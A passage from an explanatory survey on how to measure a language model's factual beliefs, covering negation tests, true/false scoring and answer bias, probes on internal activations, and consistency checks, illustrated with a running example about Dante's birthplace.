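This suggests looking at how adding "not" changes the probabilities, as well as which answer comes first. In the Dante example, it raises the ratio of Rome's probability to Florence's from 1.22 to 1.33. We would expect a rise if the model believes that Dante was born in Florence, but this one is far too small to show that it does. The tester would also have to check that "not" doesn't raise this ratio in sentences about other people.

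Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested eight models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They counted only cases where the model had correctly answered the same question without the negation. Each model repeated that answer under negation in 37 to 71% of these cases on average. One of the six sources of test items consists of unfinished sentences, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", and is the closest to a fill-in-the-blank test. On these sentences, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in 49% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 56% and Llama-3.1-8B in 86.5%.

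The open-weight models repeated an answer in the negated sentence more often when they were more confident of it. A tester might expect the opposite, since a model that is sure of the capital of Spain should easily name a city that isn't the capital. The negated sentence is therefore least reliable for testing a model's firmest beliefs.

When the models did change their answer, they often gave a default answer of the right type, whatever the question was about. If a model answers "Paris" to the question about Spain, that may be its usual answer whenever it has to name a city that isn't a given country's capital, so it is weak evidence that the model has a view about Paris and Spain.

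But some of the repeated answers may be reasonable. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question, so a model may treat "not" as a slip and answer the question the user probably meant. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous but deliberately ignored whether they sounded natural. A repeated "Madrid" therefore doesn't show that a model believes Madrid isn't the capital.

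### Training a model on negation

Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, tried to correct the problem by training BERT-base further. They took sentences from Wikipedia and negated them automatically. BERT then received the original sentence followed by the negated one with a word hidden, as in "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational [MASK]." The training lowered the probability of the hidden word $x$ by minimising what they call the unlikelihood loss:

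$$L = -\log(1 - p(x \mid \text{both sentences}))$$

The loss is zero when the model gives "soul" no probability, and it grows as that probability approaches 1. In other examples, the second sentence was an exact copy of the first, and training kept BERT's predictions close to its original ones.

The researchers measured how often the model's first answer to a negated LAMA sentence was the object that "not" rules out. This error rate fell from 21.4% to 11.9% on T-REx, and from 9.0% to 3.9% on average over LAMA's four sources. P@1 on the ordinary T-REx sentences hardly changed, going from 29.1% to 29.3%. For "iOS is not developed by [MASK]", the first answer changed from "Apple" to "Microsoft". But for "Charles Nodier did not die in [MASK]", the new answers were "vain", "error" and "doubt". These words fit the sentence, but they don't show where the model thinks Nodier died.

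A low error rate is also easy to reach without understanding negation. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, point out that a model could score 0% by answering negated sentences at random. One of their own results shows how misleading the measure can be. They trained RoBERTa-large to predict whether the next sentence would contain a negation, and to notice when somebody had added a negation to a sentence or removed one. Its error rate on negated T-REx sentences fell from 14.3% to 0.8%, but its P@1 on the ordinary sentences also fell, from 15.5% to 3.7%. A model that no longer produces the right answer can't wrongly repeat it. (With either training task alone, P@1 fell much less or not at all.)

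Yoon and colleagues tried unlikelihood training on a newer model, Gemma 3-12B. On factual questions like those in the training set, negation changed almost 100% of the answers after training, up from 58%. However, only 54% of the changed answers were of the right type, such as a city for a question about a capital, compared with almost 100% before training. They had more success with a method that amplifies the change "not" already causes in the model's scores, with a larger boost when the model was confident. With this method, 97% of the answers changed, and nearly all of those were of the right type. On the other five sources, the share that changed rose from 47% to 85%.

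These methods are not much use for finding out what an existing model believes, because retraining produces a different model, one trained to change its answer whenever a sentence contains "not".

### Putting "yes" or "no" in the blank

Instead of asking for the object, a tester can state the whole fact and leave the judgement blank, as in "Italy and France share a border? Answer: [MASK]". This seems to solve the problem of the missing answer, because "no" would be positive evidence of disbelief. Singhania and colleagues used such sentences to filter the answers that BERT-large had already given for the seven multi-valued relations. They accepted an answer if

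$$p(\text{yes}) - p(\text{no}) > \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a margin that they fitted for each relation.

The method had an average precision of 9.1%, a recall of 45.3% and an F1 score of 8.0, compared with an F1 score of 49.5 for the best list-based cut-off. Singhania and colleagues explain that BERT usually gave "yes" a higher probability than "no", whatever the candidate, and that the fitted margin was close to zero for most relations, so the rule accepted almost every candidate.

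Accepting every candidate gives a low F1 score because few candidates are correct. Each subject had about 120 candidates. If a country has four neighbours and all four are on the list, accepting all 120 candidates gives a recall of 100% but a precision of only 3.3% (4/120), and an F1 score of 6.5. For countries' neighbours, the actual precision was 1.9% and the F1 score was 3.6.

This explanation doesn't fit every relation. For instruments, the fitted margin was 0.28 and recall was only 24.4%, although another rule reached 60.9% on the same candidates. The method rejected many correct answers here too, so a tester couldn't have read those rejections as disbelief.

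BERT's preference for "yes" is probably another form of prompt bias, since "yes" may simply be a likelier word than "no" after "Answer:", whichever countries the question names. Suppose that the invented model gives these probabilities (all invented) after "Dante was born in this city? Answer: [MASK]", with the name of each city in place of "this city":

| City | yes | no | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
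| Florence | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Rome | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Tokyo | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.27 |

With a margin of zero, the model appears to believe that Dante was born in all three cities. A margin of 0.295 would single out Florence, but changing it by 0.01 would alter the result. A better test is to compare each difference with the average for many other cities, then repeat the comparison with other people's names. If Florence stands out only for Dante, the answer depends on the fact being tested; otherwise, "yes" mostly reflects the wording.

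Masked models can be trained to judge statements. Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT-base from scratch on artificial sentences that gave 200 invented subjects properties such as "good" or "not bad". When it filled in blanks, the model was right about 90% of the time on sentences it had seen and 20% on new ones. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it labelled all the new ones correctly. But the tester has to supply the labels for that training. If the examples include "Dante was born in Florence" with the label "true", the test can no longer show what the model believed beforehand.

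## Asking the model to judge a statement true or false

A chat model can judge a complete statement without the extra training that BERT needed. The tester presents the statement, asks whether it is true, and compares the probabilities of the two answers. This tests verification rather than recall, in which the model must produce the missing object. Many chat models favour one of the two answers whatever the statement, much as BERT favoured "yes" in the blank.

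### Setting up the question

The prompt might be "Dante was born in the city of Florence. Is this statement true or false?" The tester reads the probabilities of the two answers as the next token and turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{p(\text{true})}{p(\text{true}) + p(\text{false})}$$

Each answer can correspond to several tokens, such as "true" with and without a space in front. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) add these versions together before comparing the answers.

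Dividing by the sum improves the score considerably. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) compared several scores on about 6,000 statements in each of eight languages. In English, a true statement had a higher $p(\text{true})$ than a false one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Dividing by the sum raised this to 74%. One likely reason is that $p(\text{true})$ also falls when the model is about to begin its reply with a word other than "true" or "false".

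A single token such as "yes" combines three things, as *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out: the model's verdict, the word that expresses it, and the position of that word among the printed options. The paper tested ten frontier models on moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials and found that biases in the form of the answer were widespread but differed from model to model. A tester can separate the three influences by asking in four ways. Suppose that the verdict adds $v$ to the log-odds of "yes", $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, that a preference for the word "yes" adds $w$, and that a preference for the first option adds $q$. The log-odds in this table are invented:

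| Question | Options in order | Log-odds of "yes" | Made up of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that…? | yes, no | 1.6 | $v + w + q$ |
| Is it true that…? | no, yes | 1.0 | $v + w - q$ |
| Is it false that…? | yes, no | 0.2 | $-v + w + q$ |
| Is it false that…? | no, yes | −0.4 | $-v + w - q$ |

Adding the first two rows, subtracting the last two and dividing by four gives $v = 0.7$, or a probability of 0.67. The first question alone would give 0.83. Averaging only the two "true" questions would still give 0.79, because changing the order of the options doesn't remove the preference for "yes". The calculation assumes the preferences are the same size for both questions, which may not be true of real models.

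The tester should also offer "don't know", because a score based only on "true" and "false" can hide ignorance. If the invented model gives "true" 0.45, "false" 0.15 and "don't know" 0.40 for a statement about an obscure painter, $s$ is 0.75, even though the model is almost as likely to answer "don't know" as "true". The tester should vary the position of "don't know" in the list too.

### Which way models lean

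People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever a question states, which is called acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for it with questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral version of each question offered two named options, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?", whether the model agreed that the clause was valid, or whether it disagreed.

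In English, the plain yes/no question produced 31% to 203% more answers against the first option than the neutral version did. Braun also reports more "no" answers to the "disagree" question in four of the five models, and concludes that the models tend to answer "no" whatever it means. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

The "disagree" result doesn't support that conclusion. Braun compares those "no" answers with the number of times the model had chosen the second option in the neutral version, but "no" to "Do you disagree?" stands for the first option. The published counts allow a fairer test. A consistent model says "no" to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so over the 3,394 English items it should say "no" 3,394 times in total:

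| Model | "No" to "agree" | "No" to "disagree" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,115 | 1,390 | 2,505 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1,978 | 734 | 2,712 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 837 | 1,605 | 2,442 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2,105 | 269 | 2,374 |
| GPT-4o | 1,977 | 1,476 | 3,453 |

Four of the five totals are too low, so these models answered "yes" to both questions more often than "no" to both. Only GPT-4o answered "no" to both more often, and the difference was slight. The shift between the neutral and yes/no versions is real, but it could come from a reluctance to endorse a stated option or from a preference for the first option in the neutral version.

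Some newer models lean toward "yes" and others toward "no". In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about what follows from sentences containing words such as "probably" and "might". They measured bias as accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct minus accuracy where "no" is correct, so a model that always says "yes" scores +1. Bias ranged from −0.66 for Gemma 4 E2B to +0.84 for Qwen3-0.6B, with Claude Opus 4.7 at −0.25 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at +0.10. Qwen3-0.6B answered 54.8% of the questions correctly, mostly by saying "yes". Only 9 of the 29 models were above 50% on both kinds of question.

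These questions test logic, and the models mostly answered without reasoning first, so the figures don't apply directly to facts about Dante. They do show that a tester has to measure which answer a given model favors rather than assume it. They also show that "false" is a safer way to reverse a question than "not", though it still makes the task harder. Accuracy was 71.0% for "Is it true that…?" and 58.4% for "Is it false that…?", but only 29.2% for "Does it not follow that…?" Some of the errors on that last question may be a matter of interpretation, because in ordinary English "yes" often means that it does follow.

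### Correcting for the lean

If a model leans by about the same amount on every statement of a certain kind, the tester can measure the lean and subtract it. The simplest way is to score a statement with no content, such as "N/A was born in N/A." Suppose that the invented model gives this statement a score of 0.60, and scores Florence at 0.81 and Rome at 0.64. The subtraction uses log-odds, which keeps the corrected scores between 0 and 1:

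$$\log\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \log\frac{s}{1-s} - \log\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}$$

Here $s$ is the original score, $s_0$ is the score of the content-free statement and $s'$ is the corrected score.

| Statement | Score | Log-odds | After subtracting 0.41 | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 0.81 | 1.45 | 1.04 | 0.74 |
| Rome | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Content-free | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

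The model still rates two incompatible birthplaces as true. Each score comes from a separate question, so the scores for different cities need not add up to 1. Rome's result is also fragile. If the content-free statement had scored 0.65, Rome would have scored 0.49 and Florence 0.70. The correction can't change the order of the two cities, because it subtracts the same amount from both.

A model's bias on a meaningless statement may also differ from its bias on meaningful ones. Bhatt and Ivanova instead use about 100 real questions, with each answer correct equally often. They average each answer's log-probability over these questions and subtract that average from the answer's log-probability on each new question. On reading-comprehension questions, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 59.0% to 87.9%, compared with 70.8% for the content-free method. On questions such as whether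 an iguana basks in the sun, the two methods were closer, at 87.0% and 85.9%, up from 79.0%.

When Bhatt and Ivanova applied a correction to a different model or prompt from the one it was measured on, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of cases. Between datasets, the figure was 22%. To correct the result for the Dante statement, the tester therefore needs true and false statements about other people's birthplaces, tested on the same model with the same wording. Well-known people are best, because if the model believes many of the false statements, the average will mix its beliefs with its lean.

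Srey and colleagues avoid answer words altogether. They compare how probable the statement itself is after a text that introduces it as factual and after one that introduces it as non-factual:

$$E(y) = \log q(y \mid \text{factual}) - \log q(y \mid \text{non-factual})$$

Here $q$ is the model's probability for the statement $y$. The method adjusts for length, averages over five pairs of introductions, and converts the result into a probability. A rare name lowers both terms, so most of its effect cancels.

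In English, true statements outscored false ones 78% of the time with this method, compared with 74% for the true/false question. Averaged over the eight languages, both methods reached 69%, but this method's calibration error was lower, at 0.115 compared with 0.206. A well-calibrated score can still be poor at separating true statements from false ones. In Hindi, the calibration error was only 0.06, yet true statements outscored false ones just 58% of the time. If half the statements are true, a method that gives every statement 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones.

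### Recognising a fact without being able to recall it

A model may accept "Dante was born in Florence" and still fail to name Florence when asked for Dante's birthplace. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how such gaps arise during training. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. Then they trained eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on these sentences. The training data contained no questions, so the researchers could test whether the models learned to recall and verify the facts from the sentences.

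They followed the facts through three stages:

- **Learning the fact.** Every model learned to verify the facts before it could recall them. For a time, verification was well above chance while recall was close to zero. The gap usually closed with more training, but the smaller Phi model kept one throughout.
- **Learning other things.** Further training on about 1,000 unrelated sentences made recall collapse. Verification declined more slowly and settled at a higher level, especially in larger models.
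- **Learning a replacement.** When new sentences gave a different answer, the models switched to it in recall. In verification, they accepted both the old answer and the new one, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state.

The false statements in this test were fairly easy to reject because they paired a real subject with an invented answer, such as malaria with Hoibalbali. A model could do well just by picking up which names had occurred together. The third stage is the most relevant to the Dante example. A model trained on one text that says Dante was born in Florence and another that says he was born in Rome may judge both statements true, since neither text says the other is wrong.

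Davidson and colleagues then tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models on real facts from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Davidson and colleagues calculate that if Alice has the right score and Bob a wrong one, the model would accept only Alice's score in 70% of cases, only Bob's in 2.4%, both in 10% and neither in 17.6%. The calculation multiplies the rates for the two judgements, so it assumes that the judgements are independent.

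Verification rates look high partly because guessing between two answers is right half the time. Suppose that a model knows a share $k$ of the facts and, for the rest, says "true" at some fixed rate $g$. It accepts true statements at the rate $k + (1-k)g$ and rejects false ones at the rate $k + (1-k)(1-g)$. Adding the two gives $1 + k$, so

$$k = \text{accepts true} + \text{rejects false} - 1$$

whichever way the model leans. The last column applies this formula to the averages that Davidson and colleagues report for the three kinds of fact:

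| Model | Recalls the answer | Accepts true | Rejects false | Known, by verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 34% |

On average, correcting for guesses removes nearly all of the gap in these large models. A gap remains for the 2013 basketball scores, where the formula gives 68% and recall is 50%. The size of the gap also depends on how close the false statements are to the truth. Here, share prices were off by up to 2% and basketball scores by up to ten points, which makes verification harder than choosing between Florence and Tokyo.

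More reasoning barely affected recall. When GPT 5.4 judged statements, more reasoning raised its acceptance of true ones from 82% to 90% and lowered its rejection of false ones from 64% to 61%. Much of this change was therefore a greater tendency to accept statements. Some models refused to recall facts they were unlikely to get right, but no model refused to verify a statement, which is another reason to offer "don't know" explicitly.

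### When recall and verification should agree

We should expect some differences between the two readings even from a perfectly consistent model. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming a noble gas. Helium and oganesson are both correct, but almost everybody says helium. A good verifier should accept both, while recall will favour the common answer.

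To work out how the two readings should relate, they imagine a rational agent that is unsure which answers are correct. Each possibility $\mathbf{v}$ marks every answer as correct or incorrect, and the agent gives it a probability $p(\mathbf{v})$. The agent's verification score for an answer $y$ is the total probability of the possibilities that mark $y$ as correct:

$$p_V(y) = \sum_{\mathbf{v}:\, v_y = 1} p(\mathbf{v})$$

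When asked for an answer, the agent only gives one that it takes to be correct. Let $a(y)$ be the average probability that it picks $y$ when $y$ is marked correct. The probability of recalling $y$ is then $p_G(y) = p_V(y)\,a(y)$. Now suppose that somebody asks the agent for a wrong answer, and let $b(y)$ be the average probability that it picks $y$ when $y$ is marked incorrect. The probability of getting $y$ is then $p_{G'}(y) = (1 - p_V(y))\,b(y)$. Dividing one equation by the other gives their main theorem:

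$$\frac{p_V(y)}{1-p_V(y)} = \frac{p_G(y)}{p_{G'}(y)} \cdot \frac{b(y)}{a(y)}$$

If common words are equally common in right and wrong answers, the last factor is about 1, and recall needs only a correction for frequency. In an invented example, a model names helium with a probability of 0.30 when asked for a noble gas and 0.003 when asked for something that isn't one. For oganesson, the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.00001. Dividing the first probability by the second gives 100 for both gases, so the correction ranks them equally.

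Rodriguez and colleagues tested this on sentences such as "An example of a [category] is a", using Gemma-2-9b-it. With the correction, the recall score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 81% of the time, up from 67%, and the correlation between recall and verification rose from 0.32 to 0.48. A second correction, which needs less computation, subtracts how probable the answer is without any question, and it worked about as well here. On a programming task, this second correction lowered the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22, although Rodriguez and colleagues write that both corrections improve both measures on every task.

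The assumption about the last factor is harder to defend. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate this factor, and it is unlikely to be 1 when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. The correction is therefore more useful for ranking answers than for working out the probability that the model accepts one.

For a single-valued relation, the account makes a simpler prediction. If Dante has one birthplace and each city has one name, the agent must pick Florence whenever it takes Florence to be correct. That makes $a(\text{Florence})$ equal to 1, so recall and verification should give Florence the same probability. The verification scores for all the cities also can't add up to more than 1. The invented model breaks both rules. Its corrected verification scores for Florence and Rome are 0.74 and 0.54, which add up to 1.28, while its ranked list, restricted to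 cities, gave them 0.39 and 0.48, so no single set of probabilities about Dante's birthplace could produce both sets of scores.

### Which reading to trust when they conflict

The main argument for recall is that a model seldom produces a specific answer by luck. The question doesn't suggest "Florence", a bias towards answering "true" can't produce it, and any probability the model gives one city is unavailable to the others. If the model keeps producing an answer, and the answer changes with the subject, that is strong evidence of belief. Failing to produce the answer is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the belief, because it may still recognise the answer.

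Unlike a fill-in-the-blank sentence, a true-or-false question tests the exact statement, doesn't make an uncommon answer compete with more common ones, and can provide evidence of disbelief. But a model may accept a statement because it sounds plausible, because the names in it often occur together, or because the model accepts most statements. Acceptance is good evidence of belief only if the model also rejects similar false statements, such as that Dante was born in Siena or Pisa. Rejection should likewise be checked against true statements, since a model biased towards answering "false" will reject those too.

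The choice between recall and verification also depends on the purpose of the test. Recall better predicts what a model will tell somebody who asks where Dante was born, while verification better predicts whether it will correct somebody who says Rome. If the two still conflict after the tester has corrected for lean and frequency, the model may have no single view.

In the Dante example, recall puts Rome slightly ahead, while verification puts Florence clearly ahead. The subject-free control showed that Rome had an advantage in the ranked list even without Dante's name in the prompt, so verification is probably the better guide to which city the model favours. But the model also judges the Rome statement true, so verification doesn't show that it has settled on Florence.

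### Classifiers trained on internal activations

A third approach ignores the model's answer and examines its activations, the numbers that it computes while processing the statement. The tester runs many labelled true and false statements through the model and records the activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ at a chosen layer and token. A small classifier, or probe, then learns weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $c$ that predict the labels:

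$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + c)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The language model doesn't change. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that classified clear-cut statements as true or false with 94% accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. On the paper's optimistic reading, the model has computed whether a statement is true by the time it reaches its middle layers, but later layers can still produce a false answer.

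Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that such probes find a model's representation of truth. They trained probes on LLaMA 30b with statements such as "The earth orbits the sun", then tested them on negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes did worse than chance. Adding hundreds of negated statements about companies to the training data did not solve the problem for negated scientific facts. A probe that had found the model's representation of truth should have classified negated statements correctly, so these probes had probably learned something that only correlated with truth in the training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this result as a reason to judge probes mainly on data unlike their training data.

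Two of their other objections would apply even to a more accurate probe. First, people can only label statements whose truth they know, and most of those are also widely believed and appear in textbooks, so a probe could get almost every label right by learning to detect whether a statement is commonly believed. Second, the probe's probabilities aren't the language model's own degrees of belief, because only the probe is trained to match the labels.

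Another method does without labels. It looks for a function of the activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities, $p^+$ and $p^-$, that add up to 1 and are far from 0.5. It does this by minimising

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

This formula doesn't refer to truth, and a function that only detected the word "not" would satisfy it perfectly. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple statements and their negations, it met the formula's conditions well but was only 50% to 57% accurate.

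*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives the best recent reply to these doubts. Its smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "yes" on all 1,200 trials of a balanced test, so it was right exactly half the time. A probe on its activations was right 89.8% of the time, even on sentence structures missing from the probe's training data. A second probe, trained on the answers without their premises, tested whether the first was only detecting plausible answers. On pairs whose wrong version used the same words with the roles swapped, the second probe ranked the right version higher only 59% of the time, compared with 92% for the first.

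This shows that a probe can pick up more than plausibility, and that a constant "yes" can hide useful information. It doesn't show that probes reveal beliefs about the world, because the task was to check an answer against a premise in the prompt. Qwen3-0.6B always said "yes", but the margin between its scores for "yes" and "no" was nearly as informative as the probe. The probe beat that margin by 0.076 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and by about 0.01 for two other models. It is therefore worth correcting the true/false score for the model's lean toward one answer before trying a probe.

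Probes may also fail on claims that the model produced itself, which matter most to a tester. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) notes that earlier studies mostly used artificial statements instead. *Not One Belief* (2026) adds that a probe can learn the task it was trained on without revealing what the activations represent. That paper trained a probe on the first turn of a conversation, left it unchanged, and tracked its output after the user replied. With Qwen2.5-7B, the output followed the answer that the model kept. Such a reading may be closer to belief than to truth, but it isn't independent of what the model says.

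Most probes also force a choice between true and false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third class, "neither", which could help identify undecided cases. *Inside-Out* (2025) compares all three readings on the same answers: the probability of producing an answer, the probability of calling it true, and the output of a probe. The probe requires access to the model's activations, which providers of closed models generally don't give.

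For the Dante statement, the tester could train a probe on affirmed and negated statements about other people's birthplaces, using plausible cities from the same region as the wrong answers. The probe should rate Florence above Siena and Rome, and the order should reverse when the statements say that Dante was *not* born there. If the order stays the same, the probe is probably responding to the association between "Dante" and "Florence".

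## Checking the answers against one another

The invented model accepted both Florence and Rome as Dante's birthplace, a contradiction the tester can find only by comparing the two answers. A model that really believes Dante was born in Florence should also give consistent answers about Rome, Italy and who was born in Florence.

### Four tests across statements

Each of these tests compares the scores from two separate true/false questions. All the scores are invented:

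| Test | Second statement, compared with "Dante was born in Florence" (0.74) | Its score | Coherence requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Dante was born in Rome. | 0.54 | a sum of at most 1 | 1.28, fails |
| Entailment | Dante was born in Italy. | 0.90 | a score of at least 0.74 | passes |
| Inverse | Florence is the birthplace of Dante. | 0.70 | the same score | nearly passes |
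| Negation | It is false that Dante was born in Florence. | 0.41 | a sum of exactly 1 | 1.15, fails |

The exclusion test needs a separate question for each city. A single ranked list can't fail the test, because its probabilities never add up to more than 1. The inverse test works better with complete statements than with a blank, since many models can't recall a fact backwards even when they recognise it.

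Entailment often depends on a further fact. Being born in Florence implies being born in Tuscany only because Florence is in Tuscany, and a model that placed Florence in Umbria could deny the Tuscan birth without contradicting itself. The tester should therefore ask about the linking fact too. The three scores must then satisfy

$$p(\text{born in Tuscany}) \ge p(\text{born in Florence}) + p(\text{Florence is in Tuscany}) - 1$$

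If the model gives the linking fact 0.98, its score for Tuscany must be at least 0.72 to be consistent. If it gives the linking fact only 0.40, the minimum drops to 0.14, so the test rules out few scores.

Hase, Diab and colleagues (2023) ran entailment tests on small models in *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models*, a later version of their 2021 paper on belief. They trained RoBERTa-base to label statements true or false, then compared its answers on pairs where the first statement entails the second, such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain". Its answers followed the entailment 85.6% of the time. They also tested the contrapositive, which requires a model that labels the second statement false to label the first false too. Its answers followed the contrapositive only 16.5% of the time.

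A model could get the high entailment score without connecting the two statements. If a model judges each sentence separately and gives the expected answer 85% of the time, it will be 85% consistent on entailment. When it wrongly denies that an animal has a brain, it will still say that the animal is a vertebrate 85% of the time, so it will be only 15% consistent on the contrapositive. RoBERTa's scores were very close to both figures.

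*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) cites papers from 2024 and 2026 which argue that the probabilities larger models express still break the rules of probability.

### A memory that corrects clashing answers

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) tried to repair such clashes from outside the model. Their system asks Macaw, a question-answering model, yes-or-no questions and stores each sentence with the answer and Macaw's confidence. It also holds 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "if X is a bird, X is not a fish", each with a penalty for breaking it. They tested the system on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants.

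A rule applies when the system accepts its condition, and the system violates the rule if it then rejects the conclusion. This gives the measure

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{\text{violated rules}}{\text{applicable rules}}$$

A program called a constraint solver looks for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty. Changing one of Macaw's answers also adds a penalty, which depends on how confident Macaw was in it. With the invented model, the penalty might be 1.0 for keeping both Florence and Rome, 0.74 for dropping Florence and 0.54 for dropping Rome, so the solver would drop Rome. In a real case, Macaw classified a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate. It also classified a pine as a tree, so rejecting "plant" would have broken further rules, and the solver rejected "vertebrate" instead.

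The system can also put three stored answers in front of a new question. Macaw wrongly said that a swallow has gills, but it answered correctly after a reminder that a swallow is not a fish. These are the final results, in percent, with accuracy measured by F1 on the true statements:

| Set-up | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| With random stored answers about the same animal or plant | 77.8 | 72.3 |
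| With the most relevant stored answers | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| With relevant answers and the solver | 86.6 | 97.0 |

Most of Macaw's errors came from answering "yes" too often. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. The false ones included "A poodle is a bathroom." A model that answers "yes" to everything satisfies every implication and breaks every exclusion, so a tester should report the two kinds of rule separately. A model that answers "no" to everything breaks neither kind, because a rule about dogs never applies if nothing is a dog. To discourage this, Kassner and colleagues added weaker rules that run backwards, such as from having a tail to being one of the animals with tails.

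The solver sometimes changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Macaw correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but the solver reversed the answer because rats have tails and catch mice. Enough weak rules together outweighed a strong one.

Kassner and colleagues attribute the resulting beliefs to the whole system, not to Macaw alone. Macaw itself still answers that a pine is a vertebrate, and the consistency of the corrected answers comes largely from rules that people supplied. A tester should therefore record the model's original answers. The solver remains useful for finding clashes, because the answers it changes show where they are.

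### Extracting if-then rules from BERT

Researchers can also start with no rules and work them out from a model's answers. In *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023) did this with two sizes of BERT and two of RoBERTa. They looked for rules that link a person's gender and occupation with the period and continent of birth.

Their program describes a person as a row of 26 zeros and ones: five positions for periods, nine for continents, ten for occupations and two for genders. Each group contains at most one 1. Suppose the ones stand for "after 1970", "Africa", "dancer" and "female". A lookup table turns the first three into a sentence:

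"[MASK] was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer."

The sentence leaves out the person's gender, and the program checks the model's choice between "She" and "He" against it. If the pronoun the model prefers matches the recorded gender, the program classifies the case as possible. Otherwise, it classifies the case as impossible. For a real record of a male nurse born in Germany in 1905, the model gave "She" a probability of 79% and "He" 7%, so the program classified the case as impossible.

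The search for rules adapts an algorithm from 1992 and works like this:

1. The program starts with no rules, so it allows every case.
2. It generates random cases and looks for one where the model and the current rules disagree.
3. If the model rejects a case that the rules allow, the program adds a rule. It also compares rejected cases to see what they share. Two male nurses from different periods and continents share only "male" and "nurse", so it asks about a person with just those two properties.
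4. If the model accepts a case that a rule forbids, the program weakens or removes the rule.
5. It stops when a whole batch of random cases produces no disagreement, or when it reaches a limit on the number of batches.

Rules that pass the last batch probably match the model on most cases, but they may not match it on all of them.

The rules are Horn rules, in which several conditions joined by "and" lead to a single conclusion or to "impossible". A neural network's answers need not follow any set of Horn rules, and when they don't, the 1992 algorithm may never stop. Blum and colleagues designed a version that always stops, though it can take a very long time. It finds the Horn envelope, the strongest set of Horn rules that holds for every case the model accepts.

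They ran the search ten times for each model. With a limit of 200 batches, a run took 12 to 16 hours, and the same five rules appeared in every run for all four models:

- A priest, a mathematician, a footballer or a banker is not female (four rules).
- A nurse is not male.

The continent and period of birth hardly mattered. With a limit of 100 batches, the main exception was a rule that male singers were born before 1875, which appeared in seven of ten runs with RoBERTa-large.

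Blum and colleagues read these rules as stereotypes, such as "nurses are women". That is reasonable if "stereotype" means a strong preference for one pronoun, but the rules don't show that the models believe no man is a nurse, because the classification records only which pronoun is more probable. "She" at 51% and "He" at 49% would produce the same rule as 79% and 7%. To find out whether a model holds the general belief, a tester should test for it directly, for example with "Some nurses are men."

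### Why accepting every likely statement can produce a contradiction

Turning probabilities into yes-or-no answers causes trouble even if the probabilities themselves are perfectly coherent. Suppose a tester counts a statement as believed when its probability is at least 0.95, and a model gives exactly 0.95 to each of ten independent statements. The probability that all ten are true is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

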